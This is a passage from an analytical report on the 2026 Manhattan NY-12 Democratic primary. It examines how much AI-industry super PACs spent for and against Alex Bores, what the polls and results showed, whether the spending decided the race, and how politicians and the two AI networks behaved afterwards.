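| 23 June, from later filings | $18.6 million to $20.4 million | $8.2 million |

When Jobs and Democracy PAC entered the race in February, Think Big had already spent more than twice as much, according to Bloomberg Government. Bores's supporters caught up by early May at the latest, seven weeks before the vote, mostly because Larsen's group spent $1.9 million before the end of April.

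The pro-Bores side's spending lead was still modest in late May. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial online tracker, listed Think Big at $3.7 million and Jobs and Democracy PAC at $2.5 million on 22 May. Bores's side trailed on those two totals alone, but spending by Larsen's group had already put his side ahead.

The gap became large only in June. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* showed his supporters about $1.3 million ahead on 4 June. Transformer's *Dream NYC* put that group's spending at $581,549 on the same day, and by 10 June the group had reported nearly three times as much. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $9 million between 9 June and the vote, over $1 million more than Think Big spent in the whole campaign.

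Brown and colleagues reported that, as of 17 June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million and Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million. They put Jobs and Democracy PAC's share at just over $6 million. Dream NYC had spent less than $2 million, so the $10 million probably already included some of Larsen's money.

### Compared with the campaigns and the number of voters

AI-linked groups spent about one and a half times the $17.7 million that all eight campaigns combined had raised by 3 June. The groups supporting Bores by themselves spent more than the campaigns' combined total. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent at least twice as much on the race as George Conway, the best-funded candidate, had raised by that date.

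The imbalance was greater early in the race, because the campaigns were saving their money. *NY 12th District Campaign Finance Report* (Yozzo, 2026), a message to a taxpayers' mailing list, gives second-hand figures from the candidates' reports to the end of March. According to these, Bores's campaign had spent about $490,000, Lasher's about $481,000, Conway's $2.1 million and Jack Schlossberg's $1.3 million. By March, Think Big had spent roughly four times as much attacking Bores as his own campaign had spent in total.

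These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the groups' advantage. The campaigns kept raising money after 3 June, so their final budgets were higher than $17.7 million. They also get more television time per dollar. In the 45 days before a primary, stations must charge candidates the lowest rate they offer any advertiser, but no such limit applies to super PACs.

Just under 108,000 people voted, so the AI-linked groups spent between $250 and $265 per vote cast. Think Big spent about $76 per vote cast on attacks against Bores. His supporters spent roughly $500 for each vote he received. Outside spending from all sources came to at least $370 per vote cast.

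Those averages don't measure what it cost to change a vote. Many Bores voters would have voted for him without the ads, and many people who saw the ads were not registered Democrats or did not vote.

### Was it the most expensive House primary of 2026?

Gioino calls NY-12 the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Other outlets gave that ranking to the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th district, where Trump-backed Ed Gallrein defeated Representative Thomas Massie in May. Three weeks after the Manhattan vote, WKMS's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026) called the Kentucky race "by far the most expensive in congressional history".

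NY-12 cost more than the Kentucky race when spending by outside groups and the candidates' campaigns is combined. WKMS's $37 million total for Kentucky includes a little over $25 million from outside groups and about $12 million from the two campaigns. In NY-12, outside groups alone spent about $40 million. Even if all of Jobs and Democracy PAC's repeated entries were duplicates, outside spending would still be about $37 million before counting the eight campaigns.

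NY-12 also leads on outside spending alone, by about $15 million. AI-linked groups there spent more than all the outside groups in Kentucky combined.

Kentucky may still hold the record for ad spending. In early May, Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026) reported that ad spending there had reached $25.6 million, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, slightly more than the $25.2 million spent on ads in the 2024 New York primary that Representative Jamaal Bowman lost. Good Morning America later put the Kentucky figure at $32.6 million. WKMS compared its $37 million figure for Kentucky with $25 million for the Bowman race, which overstated the increase because the Bowman figure covered only ads.

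The NY-12 totals can't be compared directly with AdImpact's figures because the totals include direct mail and other costs besides advertising, and leave out ads the candidates bought. NY-12 was the most expensive House primary of the cycle by both outside and total spending, but its rank by advertising alone is uncertain.

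## The vote, and whether the money changed it

Lasher beat Bores by 4,303 votes out of 107,890.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% |
| Laura Dunn | 1,477 | 1.4% |
| Patrick Timmins | 330 | 0.3% |
| Christopher Diep | 214 | 0.2% |
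| Write-in | 166 | 0.2% |

If 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen Bores instead, Bores would have won. That is one voter in fifty. Even a weak advertising campaign could have decided a race this close, and ordinary polls aren't precise enough to detect such a small effect.

More people voted in the 12th district than in the neighbouring 10th (about 88,000) or the 13th (about 73,000), where challengers unseated sitting Democrats the same day. There is no obvious sign that the heavy advertising discouraged people from voting.

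### East Side against West Side

Lasher represents the Upper West Side in the Assembly and Bores the Upper East Side. West Side candidates had won the last two contests between the neighbourhoods, according to West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12’s Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026). Nadler beat Carolyn Maloney for the House seat in 2022, and Brad Hoylman-Sigal beat an East Side rival for Manhattan borough president in 2025. Hank Sheinkopf, a political consultant, told the paper that the district's boundaries favoured Nadler because they tilted it towards the West Side, where Democrats vote more heavily.

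Sheinkopf also expected several East Side candidates to divide that area's vote and help Lasher. Such a split probably didn't decide the race, because the West Side had minor candidates too. Schwalbe, Dunn and Timmins, all from the West Side, took a combined 9,626 votes. Schlossberg, who grew up on the Upper East Side but now lives in Chelsea, and Diep took 11,933. If Schlossberg had dropped out and all his voters had chosen either Lasher or Bores, Bores would have needed about 68% of them to win.

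Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, along with many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in younger areas and carried Midtown, Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Any explanation of his defeat has to include why he did poorly near home, where voters already had some reason to know him.

### What the polls showed

Schlossberg led four of the five public polls taken in February and March. Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), from mid-March, put him at 22%, Bores at 19% and Lasher at 14%. By mid-May he had fallen to 11% in an Emerson College Polling survey for the television station PIX11, behind Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20%, with 32% undecided.

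| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Sponsor, where known | Sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | – | 300 | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | Leading the Future | 300 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | Public First Action | 608 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 25 February–2 March | GQR | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
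| 9–13 March | Hart Research Associates | – | 404 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | – | 300 | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | – | 400 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | – | 500 | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | – | 910 | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College Polling | PIX11 | 425 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |

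The table has two large gaps. It begins eight weeks after Think Big bought its first ad against Bores, so it doesn't show his support in late 2025, before the attacks. It also ends five weeks before the vote, and the two sides spent most of their money in those weeks.

#### The rival polls of March

In early March, both AI networks gave polls to the news site Transformer, which published them together in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action's poll had Bores first with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11%. The figures match the Public Policy Polling survey and the second Schoen Cooperman survey in the table, which lists the firms and dates.

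The two firms interviewed voters in the same week, so opinion had no time to change between the polls. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, because with samples of 608 and 300 it would produce a nine-point gap in Bores's support less than once in a thousand tries. The gap for Lasher was even larger, 19% against 6%. The firms must have asked different questions, reached different kinds of voters or adjusted their data differently, but the published figures don't show which.

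Each network gained from the result it published. Leading the Future wanted donors and politicians to believe that its attacks were working, while Public First Action wanted them to believe that the attacks had failed. Public First Action's co-founder Brad Carson said the outcome of nearly $2 million in attack ads was that Bores was "leading the primary", but a one-point lead is too small to establish that he was ahead, or why.

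A poll from an interested party can mislead even if the pollster does honest work. Campaigns and PACs usually keep their polls private and publish one when it helps them, as Good Morning America explained. Suppose a candidate's true support is 15% and an allied group runs five polls of 400 people each. The results will vary by chance, and if the group publishes only the highest, it will report about 17% on average. Wording can add to this bias, for example if the pollster describes the candidates before asking for a choice.

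Conway's campaign also released a poll. Like Leading the Future's, it showed Bores at 11%, but Conway also had an interest in making Bores look weak. The poll showed Conway at 16%, and he finished with 6%.

### Lasher's other advantages

Nadler endorsed Lasher on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia. Hochul and Bloomberg also backed him, as did two candidates who had left the race, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind. These endorsements may have mattered more than usual because the candidates agreed on so much. A Lasher volunteer told Campbell and Wuthmann that she thought he knew the most about policy and would be the most effective.

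Bores also had strong endorsements, including those of the city's largest municipal union, District Council 37, and the New York City Central Labor Council. In Emerson's poll, 66% of the district's likely Democratic voters approved of Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supported candidates in three other House primaries held that day but did not back anyone in this one.

Campbell and Wuthmann reported that Bloomberg put $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher. That was more than Think Big spent attacking Bores, and about $240 for each vote Lasher received. Any explanation that credits outside money for Lasher's win has to start with Bloomberg's contribution, which had no known connection to the AI dispute.

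Schlossberg's decline also left many voters looking for another candidate. His support was soft even while he led. In Hart's March survey, 39% of his supporters said they backed him strongly, compared with 56% of Bores's and 46% of Lasher's. He had a famous name but a disorganised campaign, and critics often mocked his social media posts.

The voters most likely to turn out leaned towards Lasher. A Siena poll for AARP (2026), an organisation for people over 50, surveyed 416 likely primary voters aged 50 or older between 27 May and 1 June. Lasher led Bores 32% to 21%, with 21% undecided. People in that age group had cast 72–74% of the votes in recent NY-12 primaries, according to an analysis AARP cited. Emerson had also found Lasher ahead by nine points among women and Bores ahead by eight among men. Women were 59% of the likely voters in Hart's March sample.

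### How much voters cared about AI

AI was unpopular in 2026, but few voters ranked it among their top concerns. In a March NBC News poll, 57% of voters nationally thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue. Rogelberg cites both surveys, as well as Adam Kovacevich, head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, who says AI isn't yet a top priority for voters. Kovacevich had reason to play the issue down because his group had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, but the Blue Rose ranking supports his view.

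In the NY-12 poll for AARP, the interviewers read out a list of issues and asked which was "personally most important to you in deciding your vote". Threats to democracy came first by a wide margin:

| Most important issue | Voters aged 50 or older |
|---|---|
| Threats to democracy | 49% |
| Prices and cost of living | 9% |
| Jobs and the economy | 8% |
| Social Security and Medicare | 7% |
| Environment and climate change | 5% |
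| Health care | 5% |
| Foreign policy and defence | 4% |
| Crime and gun control | 3% |
| Taxes | 2% |
| Immigration and border security | 2% |
| Housing costs | 2% |

The poll didn't list AI as an option, so it can't show how many people would have chosen it. Immigration, which Think Big had used against Bores, was the main concern of only 2%. But a voter angry about deportations might well have answered "threats to democracy" instead.

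An issue can also affect a vote without being anyone's main concern. The leading candidates all opposed Trump, so a voter worried about democracy couldn't choose between them on that basis. But Bores could point out that some of the people paying for attacks on him were also Trump donors. That connected AI, which few voters ranked highly, to democracy, which nearly half of older voters ranked first.

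### Did the attacks beat Bores?

Some reporters counted the result as a win for Leading the Future, the network that attacked him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called it one of the network's first victories in a competitive election. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* listed OpenAI among the night's winners, although no public record shows the company paying for any of the ads. But Leading the Future may not have caused the result.

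The clearest test would have been an experiment in which Think Big sent its mailers to a random half of the households on its list and later surveyed both halves. If Bores had less support in the half that received them, the mailers would be the likely reason. Nobody has published a test like this for NY-12. A weaker test would check whether Bores's support or reputation fell in repeated polls by one firm as the attacks increased.

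His support went from 9% to 11% between Schoen Cooperman's two February polls and from 19% to 21% between Hart's polls in March and May. Those changes are too small to show a real rise, but they give no sign that the attacks hurt him. He might still have risen faster without them. Think Big also spent only about $0.4 million between the two Hart polls, compared with more than $4 million after mid-May, when public polling had stopped.

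Hart's March survey offers some evidence that the attacks hurt Bores. He and Lasher had the same positive rating, 37%, but 17% of voters had a negative view of Bores and only 6% had a negative view of Lasher. One voter in five had recently received mostly negative information about Bores. However, Schlossberg and Conway, whom the AI groups had not targeted, had even higher negative ratings of 22% and 25%, so the gap between Bores and Lasher may exist because Lasher was unusually inoffensive.

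The same survey shows that many voters had not noticed the early advertising. After Think Big had spent around $2 million, 53% of likely voters said they had heard, read or seen nothing about Bores in the past few weeks.

Attack ads can sway more voters in a primary than in November, because primary voters can't choose by party. Think Big's $8.2 million would have decided the race if it moved only 2,152 people from Bores to Lasher, about $3,800 per person. If the ads led Bores voters to choose other candidates or stay home instead, he would have had to lose about twice as many votes for the ads to be decisive, but either is plausible.

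It is just as plausible that Lasher would have won without Think Big. Prediction markets already had him far ahead in March, before most of the spending, according to Transformer. He had the stronger side of Manhattan, the retiring congressman's support and a lead among older voters. Outside spending had also often failed in the city's 2025 primary. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) calculated that super PACs spent $30 million on losing campaigns, failing in eight major contests and succeeding in four. However, candidates in those city races could draw on public matching funds, which candidates for Congress can't.

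### Did the attacks help him by making him known?

Many people close to the race believed the attacks had backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin also noticed that the group didn't celebrate the result. Asked about Bores's loss, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework. NPR also concluded, in a report carried by WYSU, that the advertising had mainly raised Bores's profile. NPR disclosed in the report that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

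*AI tried to bury this politician* (Nguyen, 2026) made the fullest case that the spending against Bores helped him. Bores was little known when he entered the race, and New York is the country's most expensive place to advertise. His campaign bought its first ad on 11 May, when he was already level with Lasher. His spokeswoman, Alyssa Cass, had expected to work hard to make voters care about AI regulation, but said that Leading the Future "started doing that work for us". The campaign's own polling found that voters who had received negative information about Bores were more inclined to support him.

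That last finding is not decisive, because people who follow politics closely see more of every kind of message and may have liked Bores for other reasons. In Hart's figures, Bores led Lasher by 38% to 24% among voters familiar with all four main candidates, compared with 19% to 14% in the whole sample. Learning about Bores may have led people to prefer him, or the kind of person who can assess four candidates in March may also be the kind who likes a state legislator with a computer science degree. The campaign also had good reason to publicise this result from its own poll.

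No public survey measured how many people knew Bores before December 2025 and then asked the same people again, which would have been necessary to settle the question. The February polls also count somewhat against a quick backlash, since one still had him at 9% after eight weeks of attacks.

Lasher is a useful comparison because no AI group attacked him. Between GQR's polls in late February and mid-May, Bores rose from 11% to 26%, and Lasher rose from 11% to 23%. Both candidates gained as voters made up their minds and as Schlossberg declined. Lasher also had Nadler and Bloomberg behind him, so his gain doesn't show exactly how Bores would have done without the attacks. But since Lasher gained 12 points, the attacks probably account for only part of Bores's 15.

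Ads supporting Bores contributed too, since spending on his side had caught up with Think Big's by early May. By June voters were seeing ads for and against him together. In one commercial break during a televised debate, three of the five ads were about Bores, two for him and one against, according to Fortune (2026).

The attacks helped Bores indirectly by bringing him allies such as Chris Larsen and coverage from national outlets that would otherwise have ignored him. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist who wasn't working on the race, called the exposure "a gift". Leading the Future therefore probably made Bores a stronger candidate, at least until the spring. It is much less clear whether he kept that benefit through Think Big's heavier spending in June.

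### Did the two campaigns cancel out?

The result would look much the same whether the ads for and against Bores moved voters by about equal amounts in opposite directions or didn't move them at all. Election returns and ordinary polls can't distinguish between these possibilities. Doing so would take separate evidence of each campaign's effect, such as surveys of voters who saw only one side's ads.

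The polls are consistent with the spending having had little net effect. Lasher led by two points in Emerson's mid-May survey and won by four. But the margin of error on the May lead was about six points, so Bores could have been anywhere from four points ahead to eight behind. Bores led by 1.5 points in the average of the four May polls, which would mean that he lost ground.

The amounts spent don't fit the idea that the two sides' spending simply cancelled out. Between 4 June and the vote, groups supporting Bores spent at least $13 million and Think Big spent about $4 million. If a dollar had bought the same number of votes on each side, Bores should have pulled ahead. Possible reasons he didn't include that an ad has little further effect on voters who have already seen it ten times, and that many people had voted early or made up their minds by the time the largest sums arrived.

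Including Bloomberg's money also makes the contest between Bores and Lasher look much more even. Ads for Bores and Nuestro PAC's ads against Lasher cost a combined $22–23 million or so, while ads against Bores and Bloomberg's support for Lasher cost about $18 million. If any spending cancelled out, it was probably these two larger totals rather than the spending by the two AI networks.

Bores appears to have gained among older voters late in the race, when his allies were spending most heavily. If people aged 50 or over cast 73% of the vote, and the undecided among them split in the same proportions as the rest of AARP's sample, Bores would have needed about 57% of voters under 50 to reach his final 35%. That seems too high for a race with eight candidates, and Emerson had found in May that his support and Lasher's both extended across age groups. Bores more likely picked up older voters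 in the last three weeks, perhaps from Conway, who had 13% of them in the AARP poll but finished with 6% overall. The supportive ads may have helped, but voters abandoning a candidate who couldn't win would produce the same pattern.

The money spent in support of Bores may also have lost him votes. Lasher and Schlossberg used it to argue that he would owe his seat to wealthy technology donors, and every new ad from Jobs and Democracy PAC gave them another example. No published survey measured whether the spending had put voters off.

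## What the winner, the loser and other politicians did next

Neither AI network had spent money to elect Lasher, and he used his victory speech to distance himself from both sides of the AI fight. West Side Spirit reported that he told the AI companies from a restaurant on the Upper West Side, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He said he would protect children, jobs and the environment.

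Rogelberg described the speech as a pledge to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores, but Lasher's message to the companies was narrower. Leading the Future had targeted Bores over a law about catastrophic risks from the most capable models, which Lasher didn't mention in his message.

### How much AI policy was at stake

In April 2026, the *Platform and Policies* of Micah Lasher's campaign covered twelve subjects and mentioned issues as varied as scaffolding and NATO, but not AI. The closest it came was a promise to refuse corporate PAC money and support tighter rules on "dark money". Bores had published his AI plan in February. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that in April he gave more detail on the "AI dividend", which would make direct payments to Americans.

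Lasher had a record on AI in the Assembly. Some of it appears in *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, a Dollars & Sense essay by an economist who hosted a fundraiser for him. The table compares his known positions with Bores's plan for Congress, as Axios summarised it.

| Subject | Bores | Lasher |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful models | Independent safety tests, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, shared standards with allies | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act; no federal proposal in his platform |
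| Jobs | Company reports on AI-related job changes, tax incentives for retraining, a dividend funded by taxing large AI companies | State bills to study AI's effect on jobs and restrict its use in hiring |
| Data centres | No rate increases for residents; companies pay for grid upgrades | A moratorium on construction |
| Children | Age checks, parental consent, safety rules for chatbots | A general promise in his victory speech |
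| Personal data | A national privacy law, penalties for malicious deepfakes | A state bill to protect health data |
| Lending | Voted against Lasher's state bill | A state bill to limit banks' use of AI |

Think Big got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher, who won, had the tougher position on data centres. He wants to halt their construction, at least for a time. AI companies need data centres to train and run their models, so a halt could cost the industry far more than independent safety tests would.

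The two also disagreed about everyday uses of AI, although Bores had told the New Yorker that he couldn't name a policy difference between them. Bores was often the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's AI bills, according to Dollars & Sense, which cites Politico. He mostly objected that they were too broad. Lasher told the fundraiser that he was the only candidate who had consistently voted to regulate AI. The economist concluded that Bores was a "big tech booster".

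That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Bores's plan to test and tax the largest AI companies. A legislator can want strict rules for the few developers of very powerful models and still doubt a bill that covers every bank or employer using AI. But Lasher had a fair point that Bores's support for regulation was less consistent than his campaign suggested.

Both men would probably have voted for most AI rules that Democratic leaders brought to the floor, so the choice between them mattered more for who would write those rules. Bores wanted to specialise in AI, while Lasher told West Side Spirit that Democrats needed a "battle plan" for the House majority, particularly for oversight and investigations. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR, in a story carried by WYSU, that even Bores would have had little effect on AI law in his first years. She may have underestimated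 him, since he was also a junior member of the Assembly when he wrote one of the country's three laws on frontier developers.

Lasher won the general election on 3 November (Campbell, 2026, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*). He doesn't take his seat until January 2027, so he has no voting record in Congress yet. Federal preemption could be an early test, because he co-sponsored one of the state laws that Congress may override.

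### Bores and Who Decides

Bores conceded shortly after 10 p.m. on primary night. When someone in the crowd booed Lasher's name, Bores stopped it with a laugh and called Lasher a dedicated public servant.

He was harsher about Leading the Future in a written statement. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," he wrote, and argued that they had instead learned how ready people were to push back. He put their spending at more than $10 million, closer to what the group had pledged than to what it spent.

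On 15 September Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million and planned to raise another $20 million in 2027, according to Gioino. Bores wants it to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats already trust and help them agree on a minimum set of AI policies. He drew on his experience with the RAISE Act, which 55 organisations with very different concerns supported.

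Who Decides will work through local groups in 11 battleground states. If it reaches its $30 million goal and divides the money evenly, each state will get about $2.7 million before the 2028 elections. Bores admitted that he couldn't outspend Leading the Future. Because Who Decides is a nonprofit, the public may never learn whether the AI employees and investors who backed his campaign are also funding the group.

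He told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the previous week, all of them Democrats. Nobody else has confirmed those numbers, and a new organisation benefits from looking popular. If they are roughly right, losing to an AI-funded campaign had not made ambitious Democrats want to avoid him.

Bores also said that 80% of Americans want more AI regulation. In a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of respondents, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little.

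### Did the spending frighten other politicians?

Before the vote, Bores's supporters predicted that his defeat would scare other politicians. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that future politicians would be less likely to pass AI laws if the industry beat him. Bores (2026) made a similar case a week before the vote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*. Bores and his supporters were asking for help and had reason to make the stakes sound high, but the prediction was plausible.

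New York politicians showed little public sign of fearing the AI industry's spending. On 4 June the legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, according to French (2026), in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. By then, Think Big had spent months attacking one of the legislature's members. Three weeks after the primary, Hochul imposed a moratorium by executive order while still negotiating over the bill. She was the first governor to impose one statewide, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026).

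In October Mayor Mamdani said he would urge Hochul to sign the legislature's bill to expand her data center moratorium and write it into law, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York’s Data Center Moratorium*. The bill had not yet reached her in early December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

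Democrats in Congress were also willing to confront the industry. The day after the primary, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction nationally until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had proposed his own national moratorium in June.

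These measures are weak evidence against deterrence. *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026) notes that Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium in March. The New York legislature also acted before the primary. Data centres are also a different issue from the one that made Bores a target. People object to them because of electricity bills and their effect on neighbourhoods. In a February poll Weigel cites, 70% of people in Wisconsin thought the costs outweighed the benefits. A politician could support a popular moratorium and still decide that writing an AI safety law wasn't worth the trouble.

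Abdul El-Sayed, then running for the Senate in Michigan, is a better example because his plan covered safety. Within a week of Bores's defeat, he proposed an agency to evaluate AI models before release and wanted the public to choose most of the board members at leading AI companies. When The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* asked him about retaliation, he replied, "I'm just not afraid of them." The pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had already spent $2 million supporting an opponent of his, so he may have had little to lose from another hostile super PAC.

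Doug Fiefia won his Republican primary for the Utah state Senate the same day Bores lost. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he promised to keep working on the subject, according to Axios.

Other politicians went further than Bores on economic policy. In June, Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies. By September, Fortune (2026) was seeking comment from six members of Congress, including Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, for a report on AI taxes and public ownership. Two House members, one from each party, wanted tax credits for companies that train workers to use AI, similar to an idea in Bores's plan.

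#### Signs that the threat worked

The clearest testimony that AI industry spending deterred other politicians comes from Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In an interview cited by Weigel, he worried that his colleagues were too nervous about spending by AI super PACs. Common Dreams reported that he urged Democrats to refuse Leading the Future's support and put forward a bill to protect workers from AI-related unemployment. Casar didn't attribute his colleagues' nervousness to NY-12 in particular, and he benefits from portraying more cautious Democrats as afraid. But his account is still useful because he talks to them regularly, and politicians rarely admit to reporters that they are afraid.

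Money can also influence politicians without frightening them. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026) found that industry groups had heavily supported members of the Democrats' AI commission. That support may have softened the members' proposals, or the groups may have chosen candidates who already agreed with them.

A more basic problem with the list of outspoken politicians is that it includes only people whom the spending didn't silence. If a legislator dropped a safety bill in July because of what happened to Bores, the legislator wouldn't announce it and the press wouldn't report it.

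#### What else changed in the autumn

Several other events could explain why Democrats became bolder. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and AI safety suddenly became urgent in Washington. Bores dated the 16 calls from members of Congress to that resignation, so even by his account, his race didn't prompt them. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, were sceptical of the alarm, suggesting that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were burning through money. They also argued that the government could use existing laws.

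Trump's opposition to regulation also gave Democrats a popular way to disagree with him. Rob Flaherty co-founded Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more AI regulation. He said voters hadn't known which party to trust on AI at the start of the election cycle, and he credited Trump with giving Democrats the lead, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November.

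These events probably had a larger effect than one primary in Manhattan. They also make it hard to measure any fear the primary caused, because a politician who was slightly more afraid of AI money in July had several new reasons to speak up by November.

The 2027 state legislative sessions will be a better test. Most legislatures finish their regular sessions by early summer, so few state legislators could introduce a safety bill between Bores's defeat and December. If his defeat frightened them, fewer should propose laws like the RAISE Act in 2027, and the drop should be largest among those who plan to run for Congress.

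A legislator considering an AI safety law might envy Bores. He wrote one and attracted millions of dollars in attacks, but his supporters spent more than twice as much and he nearly won. However, she would also know that he lost, and that she couldn't count on wealthy donors to support her in a less famous race.

### How interested parties explained the result

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress thought both networks had fallen short. Leading the Future had spent millions, but the winner still supported regulation, and Public First Action couldn't say, as it had wanted to, that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". He told Rogelberg that it was too early to call either strategy a complete success or failure.

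This is a reasonable account of the result, but it also suits his organisation, which had opposed the RAISE Act. If AI money achieves little and voters don't care much about AI, politicians have less reason to regulate quickly. He traced the whole conflict to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Anthropic backed such laws before Leading the Future existed, but that doesn't make it responsible for another group's decision to spend millions against a candidate.

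Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who believed the attacks had backfired, gave the account most favourable to Bores's side. He told Axios he thought Leading the Future knew it was "not responsible" for the defeat. Encode AI wants legislators to write AI safety laws, which they are more likely to do if they believe industry attacks will help them.

Leading the Future said little about the result beyond promising to keep backing supporters of a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". White had expected the winning side to use its victory to threaten other candidates, and a group trying to frighten politicians would normally want credit for beating one.

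The group had good reasons to keep quiet. Claiming the victory would have drawn attention to Lasher's support for the RAISE Act and a data centre moratorium, and undercut the group's effort to look friendly to regulation. Its spokesperson had told The New Republic that any claim it opposed regulation was "flat wrong".

Public First Action had an explanation ready for either result. Before the vote, a spokesperson for Jobs and Democracy PAC told The New Republic that the plan against Bores had "backfired" because the race had come down to the author of the RAISE Act and one of its co-sponsors. Brad Carson had said earlier that his side would win either way. This was true in that both candidates supported the law, but he did not address whether the spending had achieved anything. The group needed donors to believe that it had, since it was still raising money for the general election.

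Kovacevich doubted that the two networks would have another fight like this one. He said that in most races AI groups support the incumbent, who usually wins anyway.

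## The same two networks in other 2026 races

The two AI networks spent in dozens of other 2026 races but, as Kovacevich predicted, never again fought each other on a similar scale. Three days after the primary, Fortune described NY-12 as the only race in the country so far in which both sides had fought over the same seat.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all their 2026 primaries. The $21.3 million they spent for and against Bores was 42% of that total. By 26 October, eight days before the vote, they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The table splits these sums by network.

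| | Leading the Future | Public First | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All primaries | $27.4 million | $23.3 million | $50.7 million |
| NY-12 primary | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $21.3 million |
| NY-12 as a share of primaries | 30% | 56% | 42% |
| General election | $7.4 million | $1.1 million | $8.5 million |

Public First put more than half of its primary money behind one candidate, who lost. Leading the Future spread its money more widely. It spent $19 million on 35 candidates other than Bores, an average of about $550,000 each.

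Spending by the two networks and other AI groups, such as Chris Larsen's, totals $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats for the whole election cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. About a third of that went to NY-12.

### What the money bought elsewhere

Think Big's main attack on Bores was about immigration, and AI groups' ads in other states also avoided the subject of AI. An NBC News report, adapted in NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, described their ads in the year's first primaries as "about everything except AI". The ads focused on immigration and health care, according to Political Bytes (2026).

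#### Texas: Chris Gober

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, ran an ad before the March primary that called House candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad didn't mention AI explicitly, and its closest reference was to technology investment in Texas that would "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the ad and $747,000 on Gober in total, and he won the nomination. In Manhattan that winter, the same network was attacking Bores over deportations.

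#### North Carolina: Valerie Foushee

Public First's network spent $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a primary challenge from the candidate backed by Justice Democrats. In North Carolina and other states, NBC found ads funded by the AI industry that were about subjects other than AI.

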